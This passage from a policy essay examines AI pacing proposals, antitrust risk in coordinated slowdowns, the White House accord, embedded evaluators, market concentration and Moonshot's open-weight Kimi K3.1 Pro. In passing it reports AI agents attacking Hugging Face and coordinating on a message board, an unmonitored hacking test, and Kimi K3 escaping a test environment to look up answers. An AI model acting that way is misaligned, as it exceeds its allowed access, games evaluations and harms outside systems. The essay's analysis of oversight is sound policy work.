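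In this case, lobbying made the law cheaper for the largest companies to break rather than shutting out smaller rivals, and one of the changes helped keep the law from covering the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's later request for a stronger law could mean that it learned from the attack, or that it now prefers rules it can afford more easily than its rivals can. The text of the amendments would be better evidence of its motive than the request. A duty to report every escape from a test would cost a careful small company little, whereas a requirement for a large permanent compliance staff would mostly burden OpenAI's smaller competitors.

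## Anthropic's proposal to slow frontier development

Anthropic has asked for a limit on how fast the leading AI companies, itself included, improve their models. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 contains such a limit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this pacing, and its purpose is to let safety work keep up. Pacing would apply while models are being developed, long before customers adopt them. Unless governments impose it, a few very valuable companies would have to agree on how hard they compete, and such agreements usually serve the companies that make them.

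### The race to the top

For years Amodei relied mainly on competition to spread safe practices, a strategy he calls the "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as an example. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits join because of it. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

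The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023 is a good test. In it, the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. OpenAI published a similar framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Recruits may have contributed to this, but so did governments. Britain asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen companies promised to write such frameworks.

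The promise to stop didn't last as well as the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone, partly because it thought less careful developers would take the lead if it paused. Competition may have helped to spread the frameworks, which were easy to publish, but it also weakened the commitment that could have made a company lose its position.

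Critics say Anthropic also abandoned an earlier form of restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later described Claude 3 Opus and its successors as advancing the frontier. Giving that impression is not as strong as making a promise, but the change exposes a conflict in Anthropic's strategy. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

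Amodei also says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counters that if Anthropic can influence rivals from second place, it has less reason to race for first. Mowshowitz also doubts the evidence from recruits, because candidates who want a job at Anthropic know which practices to praise, so rivals may get a false idea of what attracts staff.

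Recruits and customers can reward a company only for safety practices they can see. OpenAI protected ChatGPT's users well but left a monitor off its internal hacking tests, which outsiders knew nothing about. Hiring may also become a weaker incentive for safety, because if AI takes over most research, a company will have less need to please the human researchers who care about it.

### Why Amodei now wants a slower pace

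By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that transparency laws and export controls were not enough, though they had "felt like all that was possible". On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had started to speed up the development of its own successors, which METR's work at Anthropic later supported. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents with the same faults could do catastrophic damage.

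He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast is his judgement. The attack shows that agents may cooperate against a target nobody gave them, but it provides little evidence of when they could defeat defences across the whole internet.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that time to learn how to align powerful agents would have been like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, companies could keep training models but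 would take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

His change of mind is a problem for the argument that market incentives are enough to keep AI under control. Anthropic has done very well commercially while advertising its caution, so if the argument were right, its chief executive should be among the last to dispute it.

### Three steps and five principles

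The September essay sets out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. These embedded evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
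3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

By November, Amodei wanted legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI without human restraint), and pacing of frontier development as a whole. SB 53 already covers part of the first, but the other four would go well beyond SB 53.

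Anthropic has so far done much less than it asks governments to require.

| Part of the plan | What Anthropic has done | What it asks of others |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Committed to them in September and has begun working with them | Governments should require them at every frontier company |
| Coordination among democracies | Proposed it and signed a voluntary accord at the White House | Companies and governments should agree on standards and limits |
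| Global coordination | Proposed it | The United States should work with China on safety but keep its export controls |
| Five legislative principles | Says it has taken first voluntary steps towards them | Congress should put them into law |

In September Anthropic committed to letting outsiders watch its work, but it made limits on its speed depend on coordination with others. It released new models in November, which is consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, since he never promised to stop releasing them. Outsiders therefore can't judge from releases alone whether Anthropic has slowed down.

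Amodei hopes China will cooperate in the third step, but he also wants to keep advanced chips from China. According to Mowshowitz, he supports the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for that purpose. Chip controls may give the United States something to bargain with, but they also give China a reason to see pacing as a way to preserve an American lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

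### Why neither company slows down alone

Suppose two companies compete for $10 billion in profit. If they go at the same pace, each earns $5 billion. If one races while the other slows down, the racer earns $8 billion and the other earns $2 billion. Each company that races also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt both, which costs each of them an expected $2 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

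| | Company B slows | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| Company A races | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets $6 billion by racing and $5 billion by slowing down. If B races, A gets $1 billion by racing and nothing by slowing down. So A gets $1 billion more by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get $1 billion each, although each would get $5 billion if both slowed down.

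An agreement that each company could check and enforce would solve their problem. A law could solve it without any agreement between them. If a company expected to pay a penalty of more than $1 billion for racing, slowing down would be its better choice whatever its rival did. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a thousandth of that amount.

Courts applying competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, are suspicious of such agreements for a good reason. Suppose racing creates no danger but costs each company an extra $2 billion in chips and staff. A company still gains by racing, because it gets $6 billion instead of $5 billion if its rival slows down, and $3 billion instead of $2 billion if its rival races. Both would still prefer to slow down together, but this time the agreement would protect nobody and leave customers with worse products. A court can't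 tell from the companies' wish to slow down whether they are trying to prevent a disaster or save money.

American law also leaves little room for the defence that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left any exception to Congress. Companies that lose a private antitrust case usually pay three times the damage they caused, so even a small chance of losing can deter them from agreeing to limit competition.

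Some forms of cooperation carry much less antitrust risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, none of which has to limit what customers can buy. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure but is also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

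### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei published his September essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they filed in federal court in northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They argue that the companies agreed to slow development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

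Their main evidence is that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them. They also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global slowdown of automated AI development.

The plaintiffs object to a private deal among competitors, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They accept that each company may slow down on its own or ask Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues on safety grounds that humanity could lose control of AI if profit-seeking companies settle the rules among themselves.

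The case looks difficult for two reasons. American courts generally want evidence that competitors reached an understanding, and four executives who praise the same idea in public may each have done so independently. The subscribers must also show that they were harmed, which is harder because METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up in the autumn. They could reply that progress would otherwise have been even faster, or that the harm is still to come, but they would then have to prove what the companies would have built.

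Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because the companies have to defend it and their lawyers will worry about the next one.

### An exemption or a law

Amodei foresaw the difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow antitrust waiver, though he did not think officials needed to take part. According to Huamani, Altman said that safety work need not wait for a waiver. Amodei and Altman may have had different kinds of work in mind. Without a waiver, companies take less legal risk by comparing test results than by agreeing to delay a model.

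Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". They think that until Washington shows more leadership, companies can hold properly structured safety talks without one.

Regulators could also publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they would allow. This would work well for joint testing, where companies mainly need to know that officials don't object. It would help less with an agreement to slow down, because private plaintiffs could still sue, as subscribers did in the September case. Only Congress can reliably protect companies from such suits.

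But if Congress can pass an exemption, it can also pass a law that limits the speed of development. Companies would need no exemption to obey that law, because they would not be making an agreement with one another. The law would also bind a company that refused to join the talks, and elected representatives would decide how much progress to give up for safety.

The case for an exemption is mainly practical. A narrow exemption would be easier to write than a limit on the speed of development, and the companies understand the technical details better than legislators do. Congress could require that officials attend the meetings and that the companies' decisions be published, and it could set an expiry date. These conditions would make talks about safety less likely to turn into talks about prices or customers. Amodei's version would do less to prevent this because officials would not be at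 the meetings.

Congress has shown little sign of doing either. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described Congress at the end of September as at an impasse, with President Trump still opposed to federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional task force's proposals, and that consensus was "elusive".

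### The White House accord

The government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The six were Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

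1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and the company ensures that its models do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

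The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The first two layers directly address the kind of failure that occurred at OpenAI. They apply during training, a stage the EU's Act may not cover, and a team assigned to check the controls should have noticed that nobody had switched on the monitor for the hacking tests. However, none of the four duties gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a test. The accord also falls short of what Amodei asks for, because an auditor can assess a company's controls without having the continuing access an evaluator would have.

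The accord also has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. The White House announced no means of enforcement, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the accord names no auditors. A signatory that did nothing to comply would break no rule, though one that falsely told the public it was complying might face a deception claim like California's against OpenAI.

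The accord may have changed little at the companies that signed it. They had already adopted several of its practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). This could be evidence for the race to the top, since rivals had converged on similar precautions before anyone asked them to sign. But OpenAI had some of those precautions before July, and they did not stop the attack.

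The signatories disagree with the White House about what should follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems.

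### Evaluators without penalties

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that embedded evaluators will not work unless the state backs them. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose severe fines.

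Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns $80,000 for similar work at the next desk will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. An evaluator who earns as much as Anthropic's staff will probably depend on funders with an interest in the company. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved the energy company's accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

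The comparison supports Karpf's point about money better than his point about the state. American law, enforced by a federal regulator, already required Enron to have its accounts audited. But Enron chose and paid its own auditor, and also bought lucrative consulting services from it. A law that required embedded evaluators but let each company choose them could fail in the same way.

Bank supervision is a better model for paying evaluators. Banks pay fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main American bank regulators, but its examiners work for the government and the banks can't dismiss them. For AI, a public body could collect the money from frontier companies and choose the evaluators. A team of ten, each paid $400,000 a year, would cost $4 million annually, a small sum for a frontier company.

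Official authority would not guarantee that supervisors act. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses in Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in 2023, but the Fed's own review found that they had not acted forcefully enough. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let tests continue after an alert.

METR published an unflattering finding about Anthropic, which partly answers Karpf. Continuing access would also be more useful than a short visit after an attack, since a permanent evaluator at OpenAI might have learned of the agents' message board in May. Still, Anthropic controlled what METR could publish, and Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who complains that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". An evaluator would have more influence if the law let it report directly to a regulator, whether or not the company agreed.

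### Who would write the rules

Karpf's broader charge is that Amodei favours regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as making rivals adopt tests it already uses. His newsletter piece *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Altman did postpone OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But postponing a share sale does not by itself slow research, and according to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

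Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants more than an advantage. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point" (Fortune, 2026). Baker's account is second-hand, and Amodei responded with a long public defence of the company's approach to regulation and risk.

Several of Amodei's proposals would be strange choices for a company that mainly wanted protection. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that a federal law should be a floor that lets states go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield AI companies from liability. These positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and more lawsuits. A Lawfare article notes that he repeatedly calls for lighter rules on smaller companies not at the frontier.

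The effect on competition would depend on which companies have to slow down. Suppose the leading company scores 110 on some measure of capability and a challenger scores 100. Without limits, the leader would gain 40 points in a year and the challenger 30, so the gap would grow from 10 points to 20. If a law limited every company to 20 points a year, the gap would stay at 10. If the limit applied only to companies at the frontier, the leader would gain 20 points while the challenger could still gain 30, which would bring both to 130.

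A limit only on frontier development would help challengers at first. But once they caught up, it would apply to them too, and they could no longer overtake the leaders through faster research. They would have to compete on price and for customers and chips, where the largest companies may have a bigger advantage than they have in research.

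## Competition in chips, cloud services and models

Narayanan and Kapoor expect open models and competition to spread power over AI more widely than licences would. Competition limits a company's power over its customers when they can leave for a rival that treats them better. Customers can choose among many chatbots, but most companies that sell them depend on computers rented from a few cloud companies, which fill their data centres mainly with one company's chips.

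### From chips to personal agents

Frontier models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia reportedly made 83 per cent of AI chip sales in early 2026, and Altium's *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%* gives a similar figure. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion for the three months to 26 April, 92 per cent more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was about 75 per cent, which means that goods sold for $100 cost about $25 to supply, before research and other overheads. Companies can rarely keep such high margins if their customers have good alternatives.

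Such profits also attract challengers, including AMD, Broadcom and Google (Fortune, 2026). Google, which has designed its own AI chips for more than ten years, made the most visible gains in 2026. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, OpenAI said in October that it planned to buy Google's chips, and Oracle became the first major cloud company besides Google to offer them. Anthropic's prospectus showed that about $400 billion of its computing commitments involved Google's chips. Nvidia could therefore lose market share quickly, but much of it would go to Google, which is already among the largest companies in cloud services and models. Nvidia, AMD and Google also depend on the same Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

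Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). The three largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Matching them would be very expensive. Brinkman (2026), in *AI's $3 Trillion Question*, reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before.

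Leadership changes faster among the companies that make models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that in late 2025 Anthropic received 40 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models, Google 21 per cent and OpenAI 27 per cent, down from 50 per cent two years earlier. But OpenAI and Anthropic are not fully independent of the large cloud companies. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI after its restructuring in October 2025. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Google also supplies Anthropic with computing power and competes with it.

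Personal agents, which shop, book and write messages for their users, are the newest of these products. Colville (2026) writes in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released one for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. It is too early for reliable market share figures. Anyone who can rent a good model can build an agent cheaply, but it is of little use without access to the user's email, calendar and phone, and a competitor often controls that access.

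### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a market with one very large company and many small rivals scores much higher than one with the same number of equal companies. Under American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

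Nvidia's 83 per cent contributes 6,889 by itself, nearly four times that threshold. The other markets score lower.

| Market | Known shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide, early 2026 | Nvidia 83% | 6,889 to 7,178 |
| Business spending on models, late 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,770 to 2,914 |
| AI chips in China, first half of 2026 | Nvidia 34%, Huawei 28%, four others named below | 2,039 to 2,400 |
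| Cloud capacity worldwide | Three companies with about 67% together | At least 1,481 |

The ranges allow for companies whose shares are unknown. In the Chinese market, ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) gives Alibaba's T-Head 7 per cent, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, using figures from the research firm IDC. That leaves 19 per cent. If many tiny companies share it, they add almost nothing to the index, but a single company holding all of it would add 19², or 361. The cloud figure is a minimum because it assumes the three leaders have equal shares, which gives the lowest possible sum of squares.

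A merger between companies with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, because (*a* + *b*)² exceeds *a*² + *b*² by that amount. American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. On Menlo's figures, a merger of Anthropic and Google would add 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points. Google's existing stake in Anthropic does not raise the index, which counts them as separate companies however much one owns of the other.

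The score also covers only one market at a time. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where many developers get their models. Hugging Face doesn't sell chips, so the purchase doesn't change Nvidia's score, but it could give Nvidia influence over which chips those developers use.

### How large companies stay ahead

Scale is the simplest advantage. If a model costs $5 billion to train, a company with 100 million paying customers needs $50 from each of them to recover the cost, while a company with 10 million needs $500. The larger company can charge less, or charge the same and spend the difference on a better model.

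Bundling lets a company use its strength in one product to sell another. Colville counts 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products that connect to their maker's AI assistant or steer users towards its other services. Someone who already uses Gmail, Google Calendar and an Android phone can start using Google's agent without installing anything. A start-up with a better agent would need permission to read the same email, and Google can change the terms of access.

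Control of distribution becomes more valuable as people delegate more decisions to AI agents. A shopper who compares ten websites can notice that one charges too much, but an agent might show only the seller it has chosen. Colville expects a dominant agent to charge merchants high commissions and favour businesses that pay for placement. It could also use its data about each person to set individual prices. These are forecasts about a very young market, but similar complaints about search engines and app stores make them somewhat more plausible.

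Customers can also find it hard to leave a provider. Brookings reports that hundreds of applications needed costly changes when OpenAI altered the way they connected to GPT-3.5. Research from MIT and Georgia Tech found that closed models took about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, even though open models were often cheaper, and Brookings blames this on lock-in. Closed models therefore earned about six times as much per unit of use as open ones (96/80 compared with 4/20). Lock-in may explain part of the difference, but many customers presumably paid more because the closed models were better.

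AI may also make large organisations more efficient in general. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because much useful knowledge is local, such as a shopkeeper's sense of what the neighbours will buy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter by Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), argues that AI could ease this problem by turning unwritten local knowledge into data that a head office can own and move, and by helping the head office process far more of that data.

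AI may shift ownership of a business towards whoever has the knowledge needed to run it. An independent shopkeeper has good reason to own the shop, because the profits reward effort and judgement that nobody else can supply. If a chain can use data from tills, cameras and messages to learn what the shopkeeper knows, it has less need for an owner's judgement and more use for a manager who follows instructions. But the same technology can give a small shop analysis that only chains used to have. The outcome probably depends on who collects the data, and a shop that uses a large company's agent may be giving that company its knowledge.

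*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four ways the market could develop, depending on whether customers can easily switch models and how much it costs to build a competitive one.

| | Competitive models are cheap to build | Competitive models are expensive to build |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Profits move to applications and to companies that reach users | A few large producers sell similar models, and profits move to infrastructure |
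| **Models differ** | Companies with special data lead in particular industries | A few companies lead nearly everywhere and earn large profits |

Gahntz argues that only the last of the four cases would justify the stock-market value of the leading AI laboratories. Companies that supply chips and computing power, however, benefit in all four. Competition between models can therefore reduce the power of OpenAI or Anthropic without reducing that of Nvidia or Amazon.

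### What competition authorities have done

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued in December 2021 to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, whose designs most phone processors use, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. The FTC is now reportedly investigating whether Arm is misusing its control of those designs while also competing in data-centre chips, according to *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026).

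Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face is the main current test case. Bologa reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the deal would restrict access to an important channel for distributing AI, or push developers who use the platform towards Nvidia's chips and CUDA software. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other companies' hardware. European officials are examining that promise, and ten civil society groups have asked them to investigate the deal.

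The European Union may struggle to do so, because its merger rules normally apply only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of revenue in the EU. Hugging Face falls below that threshold, with annual revenue of about $150 million worldwide, even though Nvidia is paying 86 times that amount for it. SB 53's revenue threshold has the same weakness. Nvidia has challenged the EU's review of its earlier purchase of the Israeli start-up Run:ai, which was also below the threshold. The EU's top court is due to rule in December 2026.

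Some companies license technology and hire staff from a start-up instead of acquiring it. Google did this with Character.AI, and in December 2025 Nvidia agreed to do the same with Groq, a start-up that designed rival chips, reportedly for $20 billion. Competition authorities can investigate such agreements, but they do not automatically receive notice of many of them.

Authorities have done more to keep distribution open. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser or its Gemini app. Google had used such deals to become the default search engine on phones, so the ban protects rival AI assistants from the same tactic. The judge refused to make Google sell Chrome, partly because generative AI had brought new competition. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend rules that kept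 rival chatbots off WhatsApp, and Meta then exempted Italian phone numbers from them.

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020 over agreements that had already helped it dominate search for years, and the order came almost five years later. Italy used an emergency power to act before Meta's rules had fully taken effect. Italy's approach is more useful for a market as new as personal agents, because people may have handed over years of messages and information about their habits before an ordinary case ends. An emergency order can be wrong, but mistakenly keeping WhatsApp open for a few months would do little lasting harm.

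None of these actions has reduced Nvidia's share of chips or the leading companies' share of cloud computing. Gahntz recommends rules that would help without a court case, such as requiring cloud services to work together and to let customers switch cheaply. Europe has started on the second with its Data Act, which from January 2027 bans cloud companies from charging customers for moving to a competitor. The ban makes switching cheaper but doesn't add new competitors.

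Delay is likely to cost customers money. Bologa cites the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, who argue that market power in AI causes "a double harm", because it raises the price of AI and lowers the wages of workers whom AI displaces. Neither customers nor displaced workers can easily make Nvidia bear any of that cost. A business that thinks it is overpaying for a chatbot may not know how much of the price goes to the chipmaker.

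### Whether some market power is useful

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that some market power in AI is beneficial. Training costs are one reason to take that view seriously. Suppose five companies each spend $5 billion training models that customers regard as identical. Each company can win customers by cutting its price, until the price barely covers the cost of running the model. No company then recovers its $5 billion or has reason to train the next model. Governments grant patents on new drugs to solve the same problem.

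Market power could also support safety. In the earlier example, a company bought the $50 million precaution only if it stood to lose at least $6.25 billion in an accident. One company worth $10 billion would buy it, but ten companies worth $1 billion each would not. A company well ahead of its rivals can also delay a risky model without losing many customers, and it needs no antitrust exemption because it is acting alone. Waymo fits this pattern, since Alphabet was wealthy enough to fund years of testing.

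A wealthy company can afford precautions but may still skip them. OpenAI, for example, ran its hacking tests without monitoring software that it could afford. A company that dominates its market may also become so important that officials hesitate to punish it. And if that company is wrong about a risk, its customers have no other supplier to switch to.

The argument is strongest for a market in which several companies earn enough to pay for training and safety but still compete with one another. Four equal companies would score 2,500 on the index, well above the American threshold, so a score in that range is not by itself a reason to condemn the market for models. The argument is much weaker for a share like Nvidia's, because Nvidia already earns far more than it needs to design its next chip, and its chips do not become safer when customers lack alternatives.

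Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an investment crash like the railway busts could let dominant AI companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the American financial panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised many of them into larger systems, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

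Google, Microsoft and Amazon can pay for AI out of profits from advertising, software and shopping, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely much more on investors. If investors withdrew, the cloud companies that already own parts of these laboratories would be the most likely to rescue them. American courts are also more willing to allow a merger when the company for sale would otherwise fail, so antitrust authorities would be least able to block acquisitions when the most companies were for sale.

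A crash would help some newcomers, because bankrupt companies would sell their chips and data centres cheaply. After the crash of 2000, internet companies benefited in this way from the fibre-optic cables that telephone companies had laid. But AI chips lose much of their value in a few years, while cables last for decades, so newcomers would have to buy soon after the crash, when few people would want to lend to them.

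### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models do the most to limit concentration. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't raise the price or cut off a customer who already has a copy. Any cloud company can offer the model, and competition among these companies keeps the price close to the cost of running it. That limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge for anything the open model does equally well.

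The strongest such model comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and open models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Franzen expected it to become the world's top open-weight model once the weights were public. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives it 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 58.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

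The gap widened five days after Moonshot published the weights, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, a stronger model than Opus 5.5. In October, DeepSeek's researchers put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about three to six months, according to Parekh, who draws on reporting by The Information. For most business uses, a model that is six months old is good enough, so customers have a real alternative. The gap matters more in AI research and hacking, where a company can gain a lot from being first.

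An open model also spreads power less widely than the word "open" suggests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, on which the new model builds, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, storing them takes 1,400 gigabytes, which requires 18 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips before the model processes any text. A hospital group or a university could rent or buy such a system. Most people would have to use one run by someone else, though they could choose among many more companies than Claude users can.

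### The cost of publishing hacking skills

Publishing the weights also gives the model to criminals. Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Mythos, the less restricted version of its strongest model, but Moonshot can't recall a downloaded copy of Kimi. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for this reason. The earlier Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August after it escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online.

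Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the 57.2-point improvement by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model is still more than twice as successful as its predecessor. General programming skill probably accounts for much of this success, so removing the rest of the ability might also remove much of what customers want.

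Still, the cut achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. A criminal who wants the best open hacking model now gains nothing by switching from DeepSeek to Kimi, which would otherwise have raised the best score among open models by almost five points. But someone with enough computing power could train the published model on attack material again, and the next company may not make the same choice. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) links the decision to fears that more autonomous AI could greatly increase hacking. No rule required the cut, and a company that gives up part of its model's ability may lose customers to one that does not.

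Defenders can use Kimi too. A bank can run it on its own machines to look for flaws without sending its code to an American company or applying for access to Mythos. Whether this outweighs the help Kimi gives attackers depends largely on whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. The wider choice between resilience and nonproliferation depends largely on the same thing. If closed models can find a type of flaw six months before open ones can, software companies have six months to repair it, though hospitals and others that are slow to install fixes will benefit less.

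On this evidence, the case for publishing weights is good for most abilities but doubtful for hacking. A model that writes contracts or summarises medical records spreads useful power at little risk to outsiders. An open model that solves four-fifths of hacking tasks helps anyone who wants to attack others and can rent a server, and the victims have no say in its release. Governments could set a common limit on the hacking ability of open releases, so that careful companies would not fall behind careless ones. The limit would have to rise as defences improved, and it would work only if China, which produces several of the leading open models, agreed to it.

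### Chip export controls

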